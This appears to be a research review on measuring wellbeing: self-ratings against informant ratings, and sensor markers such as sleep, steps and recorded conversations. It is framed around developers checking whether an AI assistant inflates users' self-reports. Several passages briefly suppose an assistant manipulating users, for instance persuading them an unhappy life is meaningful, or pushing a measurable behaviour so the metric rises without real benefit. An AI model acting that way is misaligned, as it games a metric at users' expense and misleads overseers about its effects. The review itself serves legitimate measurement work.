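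Self-ratings were not clearly better or worse than ratings by one family member. A version of the model that assumed all raters were equally valid fitted the data nearly as well as one that let their validity differ, and it did better on a standard test that rewards simplicity. The researchers found this surprising for something as subjective as wellbeing.

They then combined each rater's answers to all the measures into one score and calculated how closely the scores of one or more raters would match wellbeing.

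| Raters | Validity | Valid variance |
|---|---|---|
| Self | .62 | 38% |
| Three informants | .77 | 59% |
| Self and three informants | .81 | 66% |

Three informants' combined ratings are considerably more accurate than the person's own rating, and adding the person's rating to theirs improves accuracy only a little. A developer who doubts the self-reports would leave them out anyway, so the relevant figure is .77, for the three informants alone.

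The estimate for three informants may be optimistic. Each person in the study could be rated only by the other two members of the family, so the third informant was extrapolated from the model. If every informant were as valid as the self-rating and all of them erred independently, the formula for averaging informants would give .81 for three informants and .85 for all four raters. The study's figures are a little lower, so either single informants are slightly less accurate than the person they rate, or some of their errors overlap.

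Zou and colleagues conclude that parents share errors, as earlier research on personality had also found. Mothers' and fathers' ratings agreed more closely with each other than with the ratings that students gave as informants. Poor judgment by the students doesn't seem to explain this, since people's self-ratings agreed better with students' ratings of them than with parents' ratings. However, the pairs of informants rated different people. A mother and father can both be informants only for the student, while a student and a mother can both be informants only for the father. The parents may therefore have agreed more because students behave more consistently around their parents than parents do around their children.

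If parents do share errors, the family study has the same weakness as the ratings of how well children listen. The student's self-rating, like the teacher's rating, would look less accurate than it is because the parents' shared errors make their ratings agree. The finding that self-ratings and informant ratings are equally valid could then be partly an artifact.

Other samples give somewhat higher figures. Mõttus and colleagues collected self-ratings and one informant's ratings for 20,886 Estonians, and the combined life-satisfaction scores from the two sources correlated .48. If both ratings were equally valid and shared no error, each would correlate about .69 with actual life satisfaction. But more than half of the informants were partners or spouses, so the two ratings may share error.

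### Feelings that nobody else sees

All these estimates use agreement between raters as the measure of accuracy. In *Personality and Life-Satisfaction*, Schimmack says that researchers take the variance raters share to be valid and the variance unique to one rater to be error. He also concedes that agreement between raters depends on observable behavior. A woman who dreads going to work but never mentions it will rate her life lower than her family does, and the model will treat the difference as error in her rating.

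Wellbeing that other people cannot see could change the results a great deal. Suppose that 40% of the variance in self-ratings comes from wellbeing that others can see, 30% from wellbeing that they cannot see, and 30% from error. Suppose also that the visible part accounts for 40% of the variance in informants' ratings, and error for the other 60%. Any two raters' scores then correlate at .40, exactly as they would if no wellbeing were private and every rater had a validity of .63.

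| | Nothing is private | Much is private |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two raters | .40 | .40 |
| Validity of the self-rating | .63 | .84 |
| Validity of one informant | .63 | .48 |
| Validity of three informants | .82 | .62 |

The correlations don't distinguish between these cases. Adding informants doesn't help, because they all miss the same thing, which is a form of shared error. In the second case, the person is also a better source than three informants combined, the opposite of what the family study found.

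One defense of the model is that informants' ratings contain about as much unshared variance as self-ratings. Informants have no private access to anyone else's feelings, so most of their unshared variance is presumably error, and the simplest guess is that most of the unshared variance in self-ratings is error too. If much of it instead reflected private feelings, people would have to make far fewer ordinary errors about themselves than informants do, by just enough to leave the totals about equal. That coincidence isn't far-fetched, because informants have to guess at things the person knows.

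Other people can also see some of a person's private feelings. When Mund and colleagues corrected for random error in an eight-question loneliness scale, the correlation between self-ratings and partner ratings rose from .55 to .68. In their meta-analyses of personality ratings, Connelly and Ones (2010) found that informants who see someone often are slightly more accurate, but that they need to be close to the person to become much more accurate. Closeness helped especially with traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability. A spouse, at least, will probably notice dread that lasts six months.

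Still, spouses miss a good deal of how their partners feel. In *A Multi-Occasion Multi-Rater Model of Affective Dispositions and Affective Well-Being*, Gere and Schimmack had both members of 97 couples record their moods on a handheld device six times a day for two weeks. Afterwards, everyone rated how they and their spouse had felt over the two weeks. People's own ratings correlated .52 with the positive moods they had recorded, and their spouses' ratings correlated .35. For negative moods, the correlations were .67 and .37. These moods were recorded when the couple were together, so the spouses had a chance to observe them. People seem to know considerably more than their spouses about their own anger, worry and sadness.

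Spain, Eaton and Funder (2000) found much the same with personality ratings. People's ratings of their own personality predicted their daily emotions over eight days better than ratings by two informants who knew them well did.

In both studies, however, the person being rated also supplied the mood reports. Someone who avoids admitting to sadness on a questionnaire may also avoid it on a handheld device, and this shared error would make the self-rating look more accurate. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, raised this objection to earlier research and tried to avoid the problem by having people wear small audio recorders for four days. They compared the recorded behavior with predictions by the wearers and by their closest friends and relatives. The two groups were equally accurate overall, and each often predicted something the other had missed.

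Recordings are good evidence about behavior such as talking, laughing and arguing, but weaker evidence about wellbeing, because a recorder picks up only what another person in the room could also have heard. Using recordings to judge which rater is more accurate may favor the informant, whereas using mood reports favors the self-report.

A fair test needs an outcome that neither rater supplies and that depends on how people feel, whether or not they show it. Researchers could collect both ratings from many people and follow them for several years, recording suicide attempts and treatment for depression. They could then compare people who received the same informant ratings but rated their own lives very differently. If those with low self-ratings fared worse, their self-reports contained real information that the model would have treated as error. If they fared no differently, it was right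 to treat the difference as error. Zou and colleagues had no such outcome, and knew of no study that had compared the two kinds of rating using events known to affect wellbeing, such as divorce or unemployment.

The variance in informants' ratings that self-reports don't share should be tested the same way. Vazire and Mehl describe research on heart-failure patients in which spouses' ratings of the patients' efficacy, roughly their ability to manage, predicted survival over four years even after controlling for the patients' own ratings. Efficacy isn't wellbeing, but the spouses evidently knew something that the patients didn't report, and a model that kept only the variance shared by both sets of ratings would have lost it.

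### Who is right when they disagree

Better data would not settle every disagreement, because people also differ about what wellbeing is. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025), a draft article, describes two hypothetical people. The first reports 5 for positive feelings, 5 for negative feelings and 9 for life satisfaction. The second reports 8, 2 and 6 on the same measures. The second person is better off if wellbeing is a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, but the first is better off if wellbeing is a person's own judgment of their life.

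If wellbeing is pleasant experience, only the man himself can observe his feelings directly, but he can still report them inaccurately. He has to remember two weeks or six months of moods and add them up, and he may want to make the total look better than it was. So if he says he had a good month and his wife says it was miserable, she could be right. The mood studies suggest that he is usually the better source, and that the best source is what he reports at the time.

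If wellbeing is his own judgment, he has much more authority. He chooses the standards as well as applying them, so his wife can't show that he is wrong by pointing out that he was often sad. He may care more about finishing a novel than about being cheerful. She can still question whether his answer expresses his judgment, since he may have answered carelessly or picked an 8 to please whoever was asking. Lucas similarly holds that self-report is the natural method for something subjective, but that researchers still have to test self-reports.

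The third view is that some things are good for people whatever they feel or think about them. *Measuring Well-Being in Sport Performers* mentions education, career success and material comforts as typical indicators. On this view, people have no special authority on their own wellbeing. A sister may give a more honest account of whether her brother has friends and a steady job than he does, and records may be better than either sibling's account.

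In practice, the first two views will often rank people in the same order. Zou and colleagues estimated that the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings accounted for about 80% of the variance in wellbeing as their model defined it. But an assistant could learn to influence the remaining 20%, for instance by persuading users that an unhappy life is meaningful. A developer would have to decide whether that counts as a gain, and informants couldn't settle the question.

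#### The quality of life of autistic adults

In a small British study, *Child and Adult Factors Related to Quality of Life in Adults*, Moss, Mandy and Howlin (2017) followed up people whom clinicians had diagnosed with autism as children and who were now 48 on average. Of the 52 people with data, 20 had both a self-rating and an informant rating on a World Health Organization questionnaire. The informants in the study were mostly parents, with some siblings and care staff.

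The adults rated their lives higher than their informants did in all four areas. The gap was largest for social relationships, where the adults averaged 71 out of 100 and the informants 59. Only that difference and the one on a general question about quality of life were statistically significant. The two groups' ratings of social relationships were also almost uncorrelated (.01). If the true correlation were .42, a sample of 20 pairs would give a figure this low only about 4% of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the informants' social ratings varied much less than the adults', which may have lowered the correlation.

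People do not generally rate themselves more favorably than others rate them. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples, found almost no average difference between self-ratings and informant ratings of personality. So the gap here probably has a more specific cause, which may be the question informants were asked. Moss and colleagues asked them for their own opinion of the adult's life, not for a guess at the adult's opinion. A mother may think that seeing one friend a month is lonely, even if her son finds it plenty. Guessing would have been hard, because many of the adults in the wider group had lived away from home for years and a quarter had little or no phrase speech.

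If wellbeing depends on the son's own judgment, he is right and his mother has answered a different question. If it depends on objective goods, her lower rating has some support, because the researchers rated 62% of the 52 adults as having poor or very poor outcomes in work, relationships and independent living. If it depends on pleasant experience, we can't tell whose rating is more accurate, because the researchers did not record moods.

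The adults seem to have judged the same facts as the informants by a different standard, rather than being unaware of their situation. Those who could rate themselves were more satisfied with their social lives when their work, relationships and independence were better (a correlation of .57). The informants' ratings of social life showed no such relationship, even though informants had supplied the information about work and relationships in interviews. Moss and colleagues suggest that agreement might have been closer if the informants had tried to give the adults' point of view.

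#### Different settings

Two raters can also disagree because they see a person in different places. A child may listen well at home and badly at school, so the parents and the teacher can give different ratings and both be right. A model that keeps only what their ratings have in common discards information about each setting.

Rater bias can look the same as a real difference in behavior between settings. In the data that Schimmack reprints, teachers' ratings of whether a child listens correlated .70 with their ratings of whether the child is organized, but only .45 with mothers' ratings of whether the child listens. Some children may be attentive and orderly at school but neither at home, or teachers may rate children they like a little higher on everything.

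Gere and Schimmack tried to distinguish between settings by asking spouses how their partner had felt overall and how the partner had felt in their company. The answers correlated .85 for positive feelings and .89 for negative ones. Either people feel much the same with and without their spouses, or spouses assume that the rest of the day resembles the part they see. A wife whose husband is cheerful at dinner may not know that he spends his lunch breaks alone, telling a chatbot how unhappy he is. Gere and Schimmack recommend using raters who see the person in different situations. For a user of an assistant, that could mean asking a colleague as well as a partner, and investigating any gap between their ratings before averaging them.

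## Sleep, physical activity and social contact as markers of wellbeing

Phones and wristbands can record behavior without relying on anyone's opinion, a method researchers call passive sensing. Unlike an informant's rating, a step count doesn't depend on what the person has told others about their life.

A behavior measured by a device is a useful marker of wellbeing only if the device measures it accurately and the behavior correlates with wellbeing. If the device's readings correlate with the behavior at m, the behavior correlates with wellbeing at w, and the device's errors are unrelated to wellbeing, then the readings correlate with wellbeing at m × w. With m = .7 and w = .2, that correlation is only .14.

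The type of correlation a study reports also matters. A between-person correlation shows whether people who walk more are happier than people who walk less, while a within-person correlation shows whether the same person is happier on days when they walk more. A developer who wants to know whether an update has helped existing users mainly needs the within-person correlation, because it shows whether the marker changes when a user's wellbeing does.

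### Sleep

#### From movement to hours

Most sleep trackers infer sleep indirectly. Outside the laboratory, researchers often use an actigraph, a wrist-worn sensor that logs movement, typically minute by minute. Software scores each minute as asleep or awake and adds up the minutes of sleep between falling asleep and getting up. A person who lies still and worries until two in the morning may therefore be recorded as asleep for part of that time.

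Sleep recorded by a device can still depend a little on what people report, because the software also needs the times when they were trying to sleep. In *Examining the impact of total sleep duration on daily affect*, Mousavi-Raad, Neikrug and colleagues (2026) took bedtimes and rise times from participants' diaries. In *Sleep quality and the cortisol and alpha-amylase awakening responses in adolescents*, Krempel, Jarvers and colleagues (2024) had participants press a button on the device.

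The Oura ring, a consumer device, uses a machine-learning model to estimate sleep from movement, heart rate and pulse measurements. Bloomfield, Fudolig and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of Anxiety Trajectories in Cohort of First-Year College Students*, gave the ring to 556 students at the University of Vermont. It recorded an average of 7.39 hours a night, about 16 minutes more than the 7.12 hours the students reported. In the first week of the study by Mousavi-Raad and colleagues, however, actigraphs recorded about 50 minutes less sleep than the adolescents reported. The devices, the scoring rules or the people could explain why the two studies differ. A developer should therefore not compare sleep figures from one user's ring with those from another user's wristband, and should expect the figures to jump when someone changes devices.

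#### Recorded and felt sleep

Krempel and colleagues had 35 adolescents with depressive disorders and 29 healthy adolescents wear an actigraph for seven nights. Across the whole sample, the adolescents' estimates of how long they slept correlated .30 with the recorded duration. This figure is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is usually lower than the Pearson correlation for the same data. If the data were roughly normally distributed, it would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about .45, which is close to the agreement between self-reports and informant reports. The adolescents' estimates covered the two weeks before the recording rather than the same nights, which may also have lowered the correlation.

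Agreement was worse for interrupted sleep. The adolescents' reports of trouble staying asleep did not correlate with the awakenings or the time awake that the actigraph recorded.

Bloomfield and colleagues found that self-reported and recorded sleep duration each predicted students' anxiety over the semester. They studied a general student sample, although 39% reported a history of an anxiety disorder.

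#### An experiment with short-sleeping adolescents

Mousavi-Raad and colleagues tested whether longer sleep improves mood in 41 healthy 14- to 17-year-olds who slept less than eight hours on school nights. After a week of ordinary sleep, the researchers randomly assigned 21 to spend 90 more minutes in bed each night for two weeks, while the other 20 kept their usual hours. Both groups followed fixed bedtimes and rise times, wore actigraphs, and rated their mood every morning and evening.

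| | First week | Next two weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time in bed: recorded sleep | 6 h 28 min | 6 h 58 min | +30 min |
| Longer time in bed: reported sleep | 7 h 10 min | 8 h 30 min | +80 min |
| Usual hours: recorded sleep | 6 h 21 min | 6 h 13 min | −8 min |
| Usual hours: reported sleep | 7 h 17 min | 7 h 19 min | +2 min |

The adolescents who were supposed to sleep longer reported a gain more than twice as large as the one the actigraphs recorded. Some of them may have counted time in bed as sleep. But dividing recorded sleep by sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, suggests they spent only about an hour longer in bed. They also knew what the researchers wanted, and got a text or a call if they missed their bedtimes. The actigraphs showed a real improvement that the self-reports exaggerated, which is close to what a developer would hope to detect. This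 was possible because the reports and the recordings were about the same thing, whereas no device records life satisfaction the way an actigraph records sleep.

Mood did not differ detectably between the groups. Morning positive mood rose 0.10 points more in the group that slept longer, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.29, or roughly −0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations. The experiment was small, and this interval does not rule out a useful benefit. Mousavi-Raad and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which short-sleeping adolescents gained 78 minutes of sleep and their mood improved, as well as four experiments in which cutting sleep made mood worse.

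Within individuals, each extra hour of recorded sleep was associated with slightly less negative mood the next morning, a drop of 0.03 points (about a tenth of a standard deviation). But people who slept longer on average reported less positive mood in the evening than those who slept less.

Morning positive mood rose in both groups, including the one whose recorded sleep fell by eight minutes. Mousavi-Raad and colleagues suggest that regular bedtimes may have improved everyone's mood, or that monitoring itself may have changed behavior. If regular bedtimes were the cause, the improvement was real, and a developer who checked the self-reports against sleep duration rather than bedtime regularity would have wrongly judged them inflated.

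#### Sleep and depression

In the study by Krempel and colleagues, the depressed adolescents rated their sleep much worse than the healthy ones did, by 1.8 standard deviations on the daily questionnaire. But the actigraphs recorded no significant difference in how long they slept, how efficiently they slept, or how often they woke. The only clear difference in the recordings was that the depressed adolescents took longer to fall asleep (0.64 standard deviations).

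Across the whole sample, depressive symptoms correlated −.52 with self-reported sleep quality but only −.19 with recorded sleep duration (again Kendall's tau). Part of the gap is probably shared error, because adolescents reported both their symptoms and their sleep quality, and someone in despair may rate everything negatively. The questionnaire for depressive symptoms also covers sleep. But a person can sleep for a long time and still be exhausted, and an adolescent's own report is more likely to capture this than a wrist sensor.

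How well people feel they slept seems to track depression more closely than recorded sleep duration does, but it is another self-report, so an assistant could inflate it too. Recorded duration is harder to inflate, but it had little connection with how these adolescents were doing. These sleep studies analyzed mood, anxiety and depressive symptoms, so they don't show how closely recorded sleep tracks life satisfaction.

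### Physical activity

#### Movement and happiness on ten thousand phones

*Happier People Live More Active Lives* (Lathia, Sandstrom and colleagues, 2017), the largest study of movement and happiness, collected data from more than 10,000 users of an Android app that anyone could download between February 2013 and June 2014. Twice a day, at random times, the app prompted users to report how they felt. It also recorded data from the phone's accelerometer, which measures acceleration in three directions, for the 15 minutes before each prompt. The activity score was the standard deviation of the combined magnitude of acceleration in the three directions. The score therefore misses movement when users aren't carrying their phones.

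Users sometimes also reported what they had been doing in those 15 minutes. Across 23,419 such reports, reported and sensed activity correlated at .37. Lathia and colleagues concluded that the phone could roughly measure activity.

Each user's happiness score combined ratings of momentary mood with answers to the Satisfaction With Life Scale. The score correlated .08 with reported activity among 9,130 users, and .03 with sensed activity among about 10,370. With so many people, even .03 is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is too weak to be useful for judging an individual. Under the same assumptions as for informants, ranking two random users by sensed activity would put them in the right order of happiness about 51% of the time, compared with 64% for an informant's rating.

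Poor measurement by the phone doesn't explain why the figure of .03 is so low. If reported and sensed activity were equally valid and their errors independent, a correlation of .37 between them would imply a validity of about .61 for each. Correcting for this raises the .03 only to .05. An average over many readings should be more accurate than a single reading, so the correction should probably be even smaller.

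Dividing users by activity level revealed a somewhat larger difference in happiness. On weekdays, the least active users scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower than the most active, while moderately active users were as happy as the most active. Movement may therefore help identify lower happiness among very inactive people but be of little use for comparing the happiness of everyone else.

Within individuals, the links were also weak. Among 2,005 users with enough data, sensed activity had a standardized coefficient of .03 for how pleasant they felt and .05 for feelings such as alertness and enthusiasm. It had no detectable link with feeling calm or relaxed, or anxious or angry. If an assistant helped a user plan his debt repayments and he stopped worrying about money, he might be much better off without moving any more than before.

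#### A year of step counts

Wristbands can record activity that a phone left on a table would miss, as long as people wear them. Elavsky, Brabec and colleagues (2025), in *The temporal dynamics of the association between daily physical activity*, followed 1,314 Czech adults with Fitbits for a year. They counted a minute as worn if the device registered any steps or a heart rate, then divided each day's waking steps by the hours of wear. Without this adjustment, a day when someone left the band charging until noon would look less active than it was. During four two-week periods, participants also rated each evening how satisfied they were with their life that day.

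Daily steps and daily life satisfaction had a within-person correlation of .087 after adjusting for the weekday, the month and the previous day's levels. By the study's estimates, people take about 5% more steps per hour on days when they are one standard deviation more satisfied than expected. Differences between weekdays and between months were much larger. Participants took about 18% more steps per hour on Saturdays than on Mondays, and 26% more in June than in January. A developer who launched an assistant in January and compared steps in June would see a large increase unrelated to the assistant.

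Over the year, life satisfaction rose slightly while steps fell slightly, even after the model adjusted for the seasons. Elavsky and colleagues suggest that participants adapted to the study or lost some of their motivation to stay active. This divergence would suggest inflated self-reports, but no system was being trained to raise participants' answers. To avoid a false alarm, a developer would need to know how much the two measures diverge in similar people who don't use the assistant.

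More than half of the participants were regular runners, so the result may not carry over to people who rarely exercise.

#### Older adults in treatment for depression

People with depression often withdraw and become less active, so their step counts might be more informative. Kim, Bein and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions*, studied 75 people, with an average age of 71, in treatment trials in New York City. Over nine weeks, 49 received therapy that encouraged them to become more active, and 26 were in comparison groups. Smartphones recorded their steps and, from location and movement data, their time away from home. The outcome was behavioral activation, or how far people engaged in purposeful activity, which they reported on a 25-item questionnaire. Behavioral activation is a target of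 depression treatment and is quite different from life satisfaction.

In the therapy group, people who took more steps during the last two and a half weeks had improved more by the end. Earlier in treatment there was no clear link. In the comparison group, people who spent more time away from home during most of the first seven weeks improved less, the opposite of what one would expect if going out were a sign of recovery. The researchers suggest that depressed people may underrate how active they have been. Time away from home may also have included trips to the doctor. Ten of the 26 participants came from a trial for older adults who had suffered abuse, and some of them may have had other reasons to stay away from home.

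These results are fragile. An algorithm judged that participants, on average, had not carried their phones on about half of the days, and the researchers filled in those days with estimates. They also did not correct for the number of days they examined, or test whether the two groups differed. Kim and colleagues call the findings hypothesis-generating and recommend using phone data alongside clinical questionnaires rather than in their place. That seems right, and a developer would have even less reason to rely on such data for users who are not depressed.

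### Social contact

#### Recording conversations

Psychologists developed the Electronically Activated Recorder to measure social contact without relying on people's own accounts. The small device records brief snippets of sound throughout the day, and research assistants later listen to them and note whether the wearer was talking to someone, and about what. The Association for Psychological Science's *The perils of small talk* describes an early study by the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues, in which the device recorded 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, or 4% of the time, for four days and collected more than 23,000 snippets.

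In *Is Well-Being Associated With the Quantity and Quality of Social Interactions?*, Sun, Harris and Vazire (2020) used the recorder with 256 students for a week. Four times a day, the students reported whether they had been with other people in the past hour, how the conversation went, and how they felt. At least three listeners judged the six or seven snippets recorded during the same hour.

Students and the people who listened to their audio recordings agreed 70% of the time about whether the student had interacted with anyone. They would have agreed about 61% of the time by chance, because students reported contact in 78% of the hours and listeners heard it in 70%. The recorder covered only about three minutes of each hour, and students may have counted text messages, which it could not pick up. After a correction for measurement error, the two sources correlated .39 on when a student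 was interacting and .52 on which students interacted most.

#### Quantity

Social contact had a stronger link with mood than sleep or steps did. Students' happiness was 0.59 standard deviations higher in the hours when they reported being with others than when they reported being alone. Based on what the listeners heard, the difference was still 0.45. The corresponding differences in feelings of closeness were larger, at 1.08 and 0.69 standard deviations. The pattern held for all 256 students.

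The link also appeared in the recordings, which is good evidence that it isn't just an artifact of cheerful people describing everything cheerfully. Comparing the two sets of figures gives a rough idea of how much of the self-reported link could be due to shared error, though some of the difference must come from the 57 minutes or so that the listeners did not hear.

Life satisfaction shows a similar but weaker pattern. In *“Eavesdropping on Happiness” Revisited*, Milek and colleagues (2018) combined recorder data from 486 people across four samples. People who spent less time alone and more time in conversation were more satisfied with their lives. The researchers call these links moderate.

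#### Quality

A marker based on the quality of social contact should track wellbeing better than one based on quantity, because an evening with an old friend and an hour of awkward talk at a bus stop both count as contact. Whether it does depends on who judges the quality. The table gives standardized coefficients for the between-person associations with average happiness that Sun and colleagues found. The figures for depth and self-disclosure come from the 192 students with enough conversations to judge.

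| | Student's own report | Listeners' report |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours with contact | .32 | .21 |
| Depth of conversation | .37 | −.24 |
| Self-disclosure | .38 | .05 |

In the students' own reports, deep and personal conversations correlate with happiness at least as strongly as the amount of contact does. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero in the listeners' reports, where the estimate of −.24 has an interval from −.57 to .06.

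The listeners may have been poor judges of depth. Their ratings of how deep a student's conversations were on average had a reliability of only .24, and the listeners and students showed no positive agreement about who had the deepest conversations. The listeners were better at tracking changes in one student from hour to hour. Students felt happier in hours when the listeners heard them disclose more than usual (.14), but the listeners' ratings of depth had no detectable link with happiness in the same hour (.04).

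Mehl and his colleagues found a link between the quality of people's recorded conversations and their life satisfaction. Their first study, published in 2010, had only 79 students, according to *Study: Small Talk Not as Bad as Previously Thought* (Blue, 2018). It suggested that happier people have more substantive conversations and less small talk. When Milek and colleagues pooled data that included the original students, the result for substantive conversations held up, with a correlation that Sun and colleagues report as .15, but the result for small talk did not. A developer who had relied on the first study might have treated small talk as a sign of low wellbeing.

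Even if the correlation of .15 is real, using the behavioral marker to rank two randomly chosen people by wellbeing would give the right order only about 55% of the time. Obtaining that correlation required trained listeners and recordings of private conversations.

Phones record calls, text messages and the sound of speech more often than they record time spent face to face, though face-to-face time may be the better marker of wellbeing. *Why Being Social and Active Boosts Psychological Wellbeing* notes that the link between contact and wellbeing is clear for meeting in person but inconsistent across other means of communication. Someone who is lonely might send more messages than someone who is having dinner with friends.

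### Why a single marker is ambiguous

#### The same behavior can mean opposite things

A user who starts sleeping nine hours a night instead of seven may have stopped lying awake over work, or may have become depressed. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction* (Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues, 2025), a review of long-term studies of people with diagnosed depression, cites research in which longer sleep went with worsening symptoms in some patients. The healthy adolescents who slept longest also reported less positive mood in the evening, but they had been selected because they slept little, and even the longest sleepers only approached eight hours.

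Speaking time can also be a misleading marker of wellbeing. In a small pilot study, *Talking Less during Social Interactions Predicts Enjoyment*, Sandstrom, Tseng and colleagues (2016) used phones to measure 473 conversations by 36 people, without analyzing the words. People enjoyed a conversation more when they did less of the talking, so a marker that counted the minutes a user spoke would rank these conversations in the wrong order.

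A developer who has only sleep data would not know whether to count two extra hours a night as a gain or a loss in wellbeing. Other data can sometimes resolve this. If a man who now sleeps nine hours instead of seven has also stopped leaving the house, depression becomes more likely. Models that combine many sensors try to use such patterns.

#### The best level differs between people

Adolescents need more sleep than most adults, so seven hours can be enough for a father and too little for his teenage daughter. The value of exercise also varies from person to person. In the Czech study, steps and life satisfaction were somewhat more strongly linked in people who thought of themselves as exercisers. A runner who has to rest an injured knee for a month may feel miserable, while her neighbor might not notice a month without running.

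Sun and colleagues found that introverts and extraverts both felt happier and closer to others when they were with people, and to a similar degree, so there is less support for the popular idea that introverts need less company. Milek and colleagues also found that personality made no substantial difference to their results. Researchers are less sure what happens at high levels of contact. *Nonlinear effect of social interaction quantity on psychological well-being* examines whether the benefits level off or turn into harm as people socialize more. If they level off, the amount of contact may not help show whether a user with a busy social life has become happier or unhappier.

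A developer can deal with some of this by comparing each user with his own usual level, but that requires several weeks of data from before the user started using the assistant, which most developers won't have. The comparison is also useful only if his usual level is a sensible reference point. If he was sleeping five hours a night when the recording began, a change might be an improvement.

#### Causation can run either way

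Happier people have more substantive conversations, but Mehl told Medical Xpress (2018) that it was hard to say which causes which. He wanted to "prescribe" people a few more such conversations and see whether they became happier. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment on the amount of contact, in which commuters told to talk to a stranger reported a better journey than those told to sit alone. This shows a benefit for one trip but leaves open whether happier people also seek out more company.

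The step counts are just as hard to interpret. In the Czech study, the number of steps people took one day did not predict their life satisfaction the next day, or vice versa. Elavsky and colleagues think that activity gives people a short-lived boost, and point out that participants walked during the day and rated their life satisfaction in the evening. But someone who wakes up in a good mood may walk to work because of it and still be in a good mood that evening. A sunny day off could also explain both the walking and the good mood.

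Krempel and colleagues tried to determine whether poor sleep worsens depression and anxiety or the reverse, using a statistical method that compares the shapes of the variables' distributions. The results suggested that taking longer to fall asleep worsens both, but the method could not determine the direction for subjective sleep. This is tentative evidence at best, because the study had 64 adolescents and no experiment.

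The direction of causation matters for a cross-check because a marker can reflect improvements from any source only if wellbeing changes the behavior. Suppose walking makes people happier but happiness doesn't make them walk more. A woman who feels better because an assistant helped her make peace with her sister would then take no more steps than before, and her flat step count would wrongly suggest that her higher self-report was inflated. An assistant that only persuaded her to walk more could raise her step count whether or not she felt better. The correlations in these studies don't establish that wellbeing changes the behavior.

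## Predicting reported wellbeing from phones and wearables

Since single markers are ambiguous, researchers often use a statistical model to find the combination of sleep, movement, location and phone-use data that best predicts people's questionnaire answers. A developer could compare such predictions with users' actual answers, and suspect that the answers were inflated if they rose while the predictions stayed flat. This would work only if the predictions were accurate for new people and later periods, and if the model had learned something other than how people fill in questionnaires.

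### From raw signals to a prediction

Phones usually record in short bursts to save battery. Yi, Trudel-Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Psychological Well-Being and Behaviors Using Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping*, collected data for eight days from 181 American nurses aged 57 to 75. Their app recorded location for 90 seconds every 15 minutes and acceleration for 10 seconds every 30 seconds. One program detected the rhythm of walking in the acceleration data and counted the steps in each minute. Another estimated where each woman had been between location readings, and calculated how long she spent at home and how many places she visited each day.

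Researchers call such daily figures "features". *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 497 students at an American university who took part in one or more of four ten-week studies between 2018 and 2021. Their phones recorded location, calls, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices (a rough sign of company), and Fitbits recorded steps and sleep. The researchers fitted models that used the features from the four weeks before each questionnaire answer to predict whether the student had reported at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

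Researchers fit a model by adjusting the weight it gives each feature until its predictions are as close as possible to the answers. They then test it on answers they held back, which can come from later weeks for the same people or from different people. This choice makes a large difference to the results.

### Why tests on the same people flatter a model

Xu and colleagues tested 18 algorithms both ways and scored them by balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. This measure averages an algorithm's accuracy among students with symptoms and its accuracy among students without them.

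| Algorithm | Later weeks, same students | A year left out of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the same students | 0.691 | 0.502 |
| Most accurate on the left-out year | 0.626 | 0.547 |

The algorithm that did best on familiar students was no better than guessing on a new year's data, probably because it had learned to recognize the students. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues trained a simple model to identify whose data it was given, counting each student in each year as a separate person. After training on 50 days of data from each of these 705 people, the model identified the right one for 46% of the remaining days. A student who reports symptoms in April will often report them in May too, so a model that recognizes his routine can predict his usual answer without learning how symptoms affect behavior.

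A developer who relied on such a model could do harm. If a user's life improved, the model would keep predicting his old answer, and his honest higher rating would look inflated.

### Tests on new groups

A model can also fail because the link between behavior and mood was weak to begin with. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) used location data to predict whether users of a mood-tracking app reported at least mild symptoms of depression in the app. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random person with symptoms above a random person without them. The AUC was 0.82 for 57 students on a college campus but only 0.57 for 5,262 users across the United States.

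With so few students, the first figure is imprecise. If about half of them had symptoms, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, which is still well above 0.57. The researchers fitted a new model to each sample, so the drop doesn't come from applying a student model to older adults. Separate models for narrower groups, such as women aged 16 to 25, had an average AUC of 0.52. Using only people with many location records didn't help either. Demographics such as age and education predicted symptoms slightly better (0.59) than location did.

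Location data therefore did worse than informants' ratings (about 64%), even though the task was easier. The AUC compares only people on opposite sides of a cutoff, while the informants' figure covers any two people, including pairs who may be almost equally satisfied.

The pandemic was an unplanned test of how the GLOBEM project's models perform when everyone's habits change. Students' daily step counts fell by nearly half after the first lockdown. When Xu and colleagues trained models on the two years before the lockdown and tested them on the two years after, or the reverse, the best algorithm averaged 0.528. A popular assistant would change habits far less than a lockdown, but it could still change some of the behavior that a model relies on.

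### Larger datasets and newer models

Progress on the GLOBEM data has been slow. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model describe two weeks of a student's behavior in words and then predict the questionnaire score from the description alone. They reasoned that a description such as "increasingly irregular sleep" should carry over to new groups better than raw numbers. They tested the method on three of the yearly cohorts, leaving each out of the training data in turn. On a depression scale from 0 to 6, the method's average error was 1.22 points, compared with 1.26 for the best earlier method and 1.34 for ordinary linear regression. On a second student dataset, whose groups differed less, it only tied with the best earlier method.

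Fan and colleagues did not compare these errors with the errors from predicting the same typical score for every student, so it is hard to tell how much any of the models learned from behavior. An average error above one point is also large for a developer who wants to detect a half-point change in one user.

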